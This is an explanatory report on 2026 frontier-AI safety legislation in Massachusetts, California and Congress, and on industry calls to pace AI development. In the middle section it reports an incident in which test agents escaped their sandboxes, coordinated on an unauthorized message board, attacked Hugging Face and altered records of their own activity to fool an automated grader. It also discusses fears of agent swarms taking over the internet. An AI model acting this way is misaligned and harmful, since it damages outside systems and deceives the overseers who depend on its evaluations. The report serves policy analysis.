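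OpenAI also complained about inconsistent state rules. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI wanted other states to copy Illinois. But the Massachusetts audit is very similar to the Illinois one, and a lab can undergo extra evaluations without breaking Illinois law. For now, the provision would add more cost than confusion. Fowler's complaint would be stronger if several states required evaluations on different schedules and had different rules about who could carry them out.

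Fowler also compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, which checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The evaluations would take far more work than the audit. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires scarce experts, and one round of tests might barely finish before the next began.

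Otherwise, comparing the Illinois audit to a car inspection makes the audit sound more rigorous than it is. A car inspector checks the car itself against state standards, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own written procedures and may never test the model. The Massachusetts evaluation is closer to a car inspection or a crash test. It wouldn't interrupt service, because evaluators can test one copy of the model while other copies serve customers. Frontier models also change more often than cars do, with the equivalent of a new engine every few months.

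Google also opposed the provision, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Its opposition fits its preference for letting developers certify their own models.

The trade association TechNet raised a better objection than either of Fowler's during the earlier fight in Illinois. It complained that even the yearly audit would make private firms reach "highly subjective" conclusions, as WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. That overstated the problem with a compliance audit, but subjectivity is a serious problem for an evaluation, since two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree about how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe. Publishing their methods would let others check the reasoning but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

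### Who pays the evaluator

Under Rush's amendment, the developer would normally choose its evaluator and pay it at market rates, and the payment could not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to be financially independent of the developer and tell the Attorney General who funds it and what other recent work it has done for the developer.

These rules may be hard to meet. Few companies train frontier models, so an evaluator that works for one of them every four months could easily come to rely on the income. Even if it didn't, it would have a reason to keep the client happy. Under the amendment, the Attorney General must arrange public or pooled funding for evaluators, but only if the state provides money for this. The Attorney General could also publish ratings of evaluators, which would make it more embarrassing for a lab to hire a lenient one.

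### Negotiations with the House and the governor

The House had passed its own economic development bill earlier in July by 148 votes to 2, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). Governor Maura Healey had not included the Senate's AI safeguards in her original proposal. She had some reason to be wary of the strictest rules in the country, because she was trying to attract AI companies to the state. Both she and the House still had to agree to the safeguards.

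Senator Barry Finegold, who had steered the bill through the Senate, kept defending the safeguards. At an Axios event in October, with Anthropic's logo on the stage backdrop, he said that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should act too (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

On November 16 the bill was still with a committee of six negotiators from the two chambers. Alison Kuznitz, a State House reporter, said in NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) that nobody outside had a good idea of how the talks were going and that the committee felt no urgency. Legislators have until January 5, 2027 to agree on a compromise and vote on it. The evaluation duty in Rush's amendment would start on January 1, so a last-minute deal would probably need a new start date.

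The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House, would bar states from imposing audits on frontier developers, though a November revision by one of its sponsors would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, requires a state agency to decide which auditors have shown the expertise in assessing AI risks to qualify as "independent verification organizations." AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit an AI company's compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

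AB 1405 also has detailed rules on conflicts of interest. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 allows verification organizations to take market-rate fees from the companies they assess, much as Massachusetts would.

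CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying the public could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework," but the two laws still let developers evaluate their own models. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit. SB 53 doesn't require an audit either.

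| | Massachusetts Senate bill | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has new duties | Large frontier developers and their outside reviewers | Auditors and a state agency |
| AI covered | Frontier models | Any AI system or model |
| Outside review | Compulsory yearly audit, and an evaluation at least every 120 days | Voluntary |
| Reports by reviewers | Evaluators publish their findings on each developer's models | Verification organizations report yearly on their own methods and funding |
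| Status | In negotiation in mid-November 2026 | Signed September 9, 2026 |

Anthropic backed the California bills in August. OpenAI announced its support on the day Newsom signed them, in a post by Lehane titled *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. That was too late to influence legislators, because the Senate had given SB 813 its final approval on August 30 by 37 votes to 0.

The two companies could agree because the bills did not address their dispute over Massachusetts. Neither company had to accept a schedule of evaluations or let an outsider publish a verdict on its models. Anthropic could see the bills as a way to produce the qualified evaluators that a stricter law would need. OpenAI had been asking for auditing standards since May. The bills also gave developers a small incentive to volunteer for audits, because a completed audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over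 harm caused by AI. This protection is far weaker than the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, since a court can consider the audit and still find the developer negligent.

SB 813 had also become milder shortly before it passed. Until August 24, the bill would have created a state AI safety commission and required the state to write safety standards. Some outlets missed the change, including Gizmodo, which reported after the signing that the law created the commission.

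The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the amendments but still asked legislators to reject SB 813. OpenAI endorsed the bill about two weeks later. The association argued that California was credentialing auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit. It also thought the lawsuit clause might make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, because a company without one could look careless in court. That worry is reasonable, because the final text provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability but gives no such assurance to a company that never had an audit.

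Most of the association's members sell business software and don't train frontier models. The Massachusetts provision would probably not apply to them, while SB 813 covers AI of every kind and size. This may help explain why the association opposed a bill that two frontier labs supported.

On September 18 Newsom signed an executive order that moved the main deadlines for both laws forward into 2027. According to Mondaq, he also asked for advice by November 16 on placing verification organizations inside frontier labs to check the labs' risk assessments. If California made those checks compulsory, its system would come much closer to the one OpenAI opposed in Massachusetts.

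## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

The bills in Massachusetts and California concern who checks frontier models and don't limit how fast developers may train new ones. On September 12, 2026, three days after Newsom signed the California laws, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day. Unlike publishing a safety plan, slowing down alone puts a lab behind its competitors, so the argument turned to whether all the labs would slow down and who could make them.

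### The breach of Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation

Senior people at rival labs had already raised the idea in July. Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao signed the petition Pacing the Frontier, as did hundreds of OpenAI employees. The petition said that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, but that competition made it hard for any company to act alone, according to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*.

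The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, also in July, gave them a concrete example. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, on about 1,200 agents, copies of a model that work through tasks on their own. Most ran an unreleased research model. They escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a note by the law firm Holland & Knight. About 700 joined an attack, and one ran code on another company's systems, according to an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described in Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the agents expected to find some of the test's answers at Hugging Face, and that they altered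 records of their own activity to fool the automated grader.

After the breach, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and suspended work on its next Astra model.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that could improve itself. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to the Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

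Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them but felt compelled to race because someone less careful might otherwise win. He was still optimistic about coordination. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reports that he thought the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable.

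Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade above 10 percent. Their alarm is hard to explain as marketing, since Coxon was leaving the industry and Hubinger was criticizing his own employer's readiness, but it does not prove that the danger is that large.

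### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that he feared a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months with a network of hijacked computers. He admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

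Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models were then so weak that studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so he thought researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two. He acknowledged that the delay would have a downside, because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

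Amodei's first step is for each frontier lab to admit "embedded evaluators" from outside organizations such as METR. They would have continuing access, much like an employee's, to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the lab trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting them, and he wanted governments to require other labs to do the same. Because the evaluators would always be present, there would be no gaps between visits as there are under the Massachusetts schedule.

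The second step would require rival labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Under US antitrust law, such a deal could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, and Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Holland & Knight warned that the existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A Lawfare article argued that uncertainty over antitrust law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety.

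He thought regulation would work best because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted the labs to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In the third step, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for such agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the Cold War SALT agreements that capped missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data center can tell whether it is training a successor model or answering questions about recipes. This is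 a serious problem for a treaty with China, but less so among American labs, where embedded evaluators could watch the training.

### Who agreed and who objected

Altman wrote on X that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) quotes both posts.

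Altman's promise is surprising because OpenAI was then opposing compulsory outside evaluations in Massachusetts. Embedded evaluators would see more of the company than evaluators who visited every four months. But OpenAI could negotiate the terms of a voluntary arrangement, whereas Massachusetts would impose them.

Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases without slowing research would leave out much of what Amodei wanted, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running a model that OpenAI had not released.

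Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay but said the details still needed work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed "deliberate pacing" with human oversight of advanced systems. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* placed both men between those who wanted to slow AI development and those who wanted to speed it up.

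The newspaper put Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the second group. He argued that no company should ask the government for more AI regulation. Nvidia has more at stake in a slowdown than in a law about safety plans, because labs that train fewer or smaller models need fewer chips. After meeting Trump later that month, Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026).

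David Sacks replied that the labs set the technological frontier themselves, which implies that they could slow down without government help. Each lab could do so separately, but that doesn't address Amodei's worry that a lab acting alone would lose its place to another.

Mark Zuckerberg thought the greater danger was a few companies controlling AI, and he warned that rules delaying American releases would give China the lead. But he acknowledged safety concerns and signaled that Meta might not openly release its most powerful future models.

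Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responded by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued decades ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's theory supports Trump's suspicion of the labs' motives, but it also suggests that the labs did not expect the rules to bankrupt them.

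The Chinese government showed little interest in the third step. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Earlier that day he had promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Polling still gave him some reason to hold the meeting. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 percent of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026).

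Trump, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls, internal risk reviews, an outside auditor to check that the controls worked, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Ashley Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Zuckerberg, who had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

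None of these promises would slow AI development. The outside auditor would do roughly what a compliance auditor does in Illinois, but without a law to enforce the result. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of appointing about ten people to oversee it. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the signers left open later legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps."

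The signers described the accord modestly. Zuckerberg called it a start. Musk said the companies would be "grading each other's homework," which he thought better than grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Amodei said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion." He later credited the accord with promoting steps similar to embedded evaluation, but it contained nothing like his second step, so Huang could sign it without conceding anything to him about pace.

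### Who could stop a release

In November, Pielemeier and colleagues compared five policy programs. Judging by their comparison, if a lab wanted to release a model that outside testers thought could carry out a devastating cyberattack, and the lab disagreed, the outcome would depend heavily on whose program was in force.

Anthropic's proposed agency could block the model, and a regulator could refuse it a license under Microsoft's scheme. Microsoft also wanted developers to notify the government before large training runs and operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disconnect a misbehaving system. But Microsoft published these proposals in 2023, three years before Nadella endorsed pacing, so they are weak evidence of how much government control the company would accept now.

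Google would largely let the lab decide whether to release a model. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a lab would certify it to the Federal AI Regulation Organization, an industry-funded body that Google proposes. Pielemeier and colleagues read this as certification rather than a discretionary government power to block a release. Established audit firms would visit every year, at first mainly to check whether the lab had followed its own process. In the example, a lab that sincerely disagreed with the testers could probably certify its model and release it.

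OpenAI's program leaves the outcome open, because it does not settle whether the federal testing center could stop the release.

In "The Future Is for Everyone," Zuckerberg rejects review before release and warns that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month. He offers to give the government Meta's models while they are still being trained, along with technical staff to help examine them. Officials could then learn of a danger and prepare defenses earlier than they could with a test just before release, but they could not make Meta delay the release. Zuckerberg does not mention an external audit in the program, although he promised one in the White House accord.

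Amodei and Altman had agreed in September on slowing down, but when each published a new proposal on November 30, they still disagreed about who should decide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model as well as its release. A lab with a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, except for safety work. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a lab could pass only with matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

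Altman and Brockman also wanted thresholds, but proposed that the labs agree on them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan gives governments no specific role and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement. In June, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* had argued that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI.

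Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it, but Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody could measure the frontier. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step toward a common one.

The government's power to block models drew criticism from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a Y Combinator-backed video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office," according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models gives that worry some support. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for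 AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar thought Amodei's plan too weak and wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Days earlier, lab leaders had quarreled over whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees expected people to hand over this power and thought that in many cases they should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, supported keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will. On November 30 Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The quarrel concerned the distant aim of AI development and did little to settle who could stop a dangerous release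 now.

### What slowing down has cost

If a lab's rivals will never slow down, it can safely promise to slow down when they do. Anthropic made a conditional promise of this kind before September, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed it as one the company would never have to keep. Il Foglio suggested separating commitments that burden the company making them from demands that also bind its competitors. By that standard, Amodei's first step was a commitment, and his second and third were demands.

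Anthropic has since taken several steps on its own. It hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

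Tech Trenches objected that only Anthropic knows when pretraining would otherwise have begun, and that the company will decide when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models in November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced the delay, though an index change that day forced some funds to buy them.

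The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed it to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have brought legal trouble. It is less clear how much of it was a sacrifice for the public, because better protection against theft also serves Anthropic's business. The company's new waiting period is a smaller concession. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone.

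OpenAI also made sacrifices. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on September 28 it held back a new Astra model that had failed to meet its safety standards. Altman ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, citing safety, but he said the company felt no pressure to list, so this decision is weak evidence of sacrifice.

Hassabis's support had no obvious effect on Google's releases. Freedom Bunker reported that Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. But releases are a poor measure of training speed, and Anthropic was also releasing models in those weeks.

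The objection that each lab can wait for the others is much stronger against a joint slowdown. In October, Altman presented three proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. At the end of November, he and Brockman were still asking for shared standards and complaining that OpenAI could not tell whether other labs followed comparable ones. Embedded evaluators with enough access could tell them. But the labs had not yet provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets, the newsletter writer Zvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

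## Anthropic's draft federal bill

About six weeks before Amodei called for a law that could block the training of dangerous models, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. Several people who had advocated for the same state laws as Anthropic thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They compared it with Anthropic's own policy framework from June 2026 and with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July.

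### Anthropic's June framework

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes any of the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and give an outside evaluator their most capable models and the unredacted report. The evaluator would then publish its own view of the risk. The Massachusetts Senate's evaluation rule closely matches this part of the framework, including the plans for rating evaluators, which helps explain Anthropic's enthusiasm for the rule.

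Anthropic was less definite about who should be able to block a model, and listed options. An agency might fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases make it restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to sue instead of acting alone. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency might act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

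In the framework, Anthropic argued that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework," and that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic called the framework the strongest policy proposal so far from any frontier lab or policymaker when it announced a gift to Public First Action.

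### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules on catastrophic risk became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

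The act has three tiers of duties, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each model it releases and report safety incidents.
- A company that has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years must publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for a yearly compliance audit.
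- A company with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period must also hire an independent verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

Unlike California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the government decide what a safety plan must contain. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements. The same official would license the verification organizations, which would report at least every six months. An organization could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer about the problem and been ignored. This would give the organizations a reason to be strict even though developers hire them.

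Under the proposed standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is looser than it sounds, because a developer that expects its models to cure most diseases could use the test to justify a great deal of risk.

In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target.

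### The leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

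Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not regulate a model likely to kill only a few people. That is a fair criticism of the blocking power, although the draft's other duties and ordinary lawsuits would still apply. But the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 use the same figures. A bigger difference is that the FRONTIER Act's emergency power also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Commerce could use that power against a model that was about to help someone make nerve gas, which it probably could not do under Anthropic's draft.

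Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each lab regularly. The lab could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. Labs also hire the evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but the two bills differ on licensing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves.

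| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Anthropic's draft, as leaked in October |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety plans and reviews them every year | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| Evaluator standards | Commerce licenses evaluators and can revoke a license | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
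| Blocking power | The Commerce Secretary can order a halt, which the developer can then challenge | Commerce must first persuade a federal judge |
| Preemption | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting | Overrides state rules on the same subjects, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Security | Safety plans must cover protection of model weights; developers report any theft within 72 hours | Better provisions on company security, in Hashim's judgment |

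Hashim also preferred the draft's treatment of automated AI research and of models that break containment.

### One dangerous model under both bills

To compare the two procedures, suppose a large lab's staff are using an unreleased model. On a Monday morning, the lab's outside evaluators conclude that the model could disable a regional power grid and might do so within days. The lab disagrees and keeps the model running.

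Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary to a danger, and the Secretary can then order the lab to stop using the model based on a preliminary finding. The lab would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too close, so the model could be off within those 72 hours. The first order expires after 45 days. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must make a written finding, which lasts 90 days, and a new one for each renewal. The lab can demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Each violation of the order could cost the lab up to $10 million a day.

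Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators have the same 72 hours, but the model stays on after Commerce receives their report. The department has to prepare its own detailed case. A judge then decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and must consider the harm a halt would do to the lab, its users and the public. In this example, the attack is days away. A judge might act within a day or two if the evidence were overwhelming, but a lab with good lawyers and its own test results could probably make the case last much longer.

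Both procedures fail if the Commerce Secretary doesn't want to act. The FRONTIER Act would probably still let a state ask a court to stop the model under the state's general laws, but Anthropic's draft would prevent that too.

### The objections

Nathan Calvin of Encode was angriest that the bill combined weak federal power with no state power. In posts collected by the newsletter thezvi, he argued that the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does. No state court seems to have halted a frontier model yet, so the protection Calvin wanted to keep is untested. But in October, eight states that were suing OpenAI tried to use it, asking for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

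Hashim objected that the draft could not adapt. The Commerce Department could never write stricter standards, and the states would no longer have the power to do so, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. This inflexibility is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own forecasts. Its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027.

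Anthropic had said in June that federal law should preempt state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, argued that by this test the draft bill should not have overridden any state law. The framework recommended published standards for evaluators and suggested exploring licenses for them, and the draft included neither.

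Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, was the harshest critic of Anthropic's motives. He concluded that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. He also objected to the timing, because Anthropic was offering preemption just before an election that Republicans were likely to lose. He thought supporters of regulation no longer needed such a compromise, and noted that Meta had just withdrawn $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms.

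Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had condemned the Illinois liability shield, viewed this bill more favorably. He called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other labs had. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but pointed out that those two powers would be the easiest for a president who disliked a particular AI company to abuse. He also preferred the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information. After reading Calvin's criticism, he added that the lack of licensing was "kind of wild," since evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least demanding review.

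### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered within days. Cimino said in the reply, which Mowshowitz quoted at length, that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill. The draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law.

Cimino made one firm promise, to rewrite the preemption clause, whose wording he called "not precise enough," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether labs are able to shut their models down. The first change would answer part of Hashim's complaint about rigidity. The second falls short of what Calvin wanted, because states could require labs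 to be able to shut down a model without necessarily having the power to order a shutdown.

On the other points, Cimino was open to change but committed to less:

- **Blocking a model:** He defended the need for a court but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used."
- **The harm threshold:** He said it came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it.
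- **Evaluators:** Anthropic would soon propose requirements for them and was still considering how to stop labs from shopping for lenient ones.
- **Incidents:** Anthropic was looking into stricter reporting rules.

He also pointed to two changes Anthropic made after the summer's incidents. The draft would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model, and labs would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement, but complained that a breach like the one at Hugging Face would not trigger anything in the bill, because it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. That may be true of the blocking power, but on Cimino's account the lab would have had to report the breach.

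Cimino said the draft included the preemption clause partly because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit the states. This was a reasonable concern in October, when Republicans controlled both chambers. But offering preemption at the start leaves less to bargain with later, and Obernolte and Trahan had already offered a version of it in exchange for stronger federal powers.

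### Whether Anthropic's treatment justifies a court

After the Pentagon's ban in February and the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic had better reason than any other lab to want a judge involved. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce switch off a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and by Amodei's account a delay of that length matters in the race between labs. An administration could therefore do a company serious damage with a groundless order, even if a hearing or court later overturned it, and the threat of one might make the company give in on another issue.

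But the draft might not have prevented either action. The Pentagon's ban did not suspend a model, and the June order relied on export controls, which Cimino said the draft would leave in place. The FRONTIER Act might have protected Anthropic better than the draft in June, because it makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could have tried to get around this by giving a different reason for the restriction.

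In the June framework, Anthropic had also suggested a way to keep court review without the delay: an emergency order might take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld it. Mowshowitz wanted roughly this and noted that workplace-safety law already lets the government get a temporary order before the employer can respond. A developer whose model is wrongly halted for a week or two loses sales and perhaps part of its lead, but nobody can undo the harm if a court takes too long over a model that can disable a power grid. Anthropic's own warnings about swarms of agents taking over the internet make acting too late look like a much worse mistake than wrongly halting a model.

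Distrust of the president is some reason not to let the Commerce Department license evaluators, since a hostile official could reject the ones a lab had chosen. But it doesn't explain why the draft bars state courts from suspending a model, because state judges don't work for the president. That clause protects a lab's business by preventing courts in fifty states from stopping its products, and Anthropic's critics had good grounds for treating it as self-interested.

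### Three stronger bills

Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised draft by December 4. Amodei's outline of November 30 went further than the October text. For example, Common Dreams reported that it would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. But an outline can't resolve much of the October criticism, which concerned legal wording, such as how a court should treat the government's evidence.

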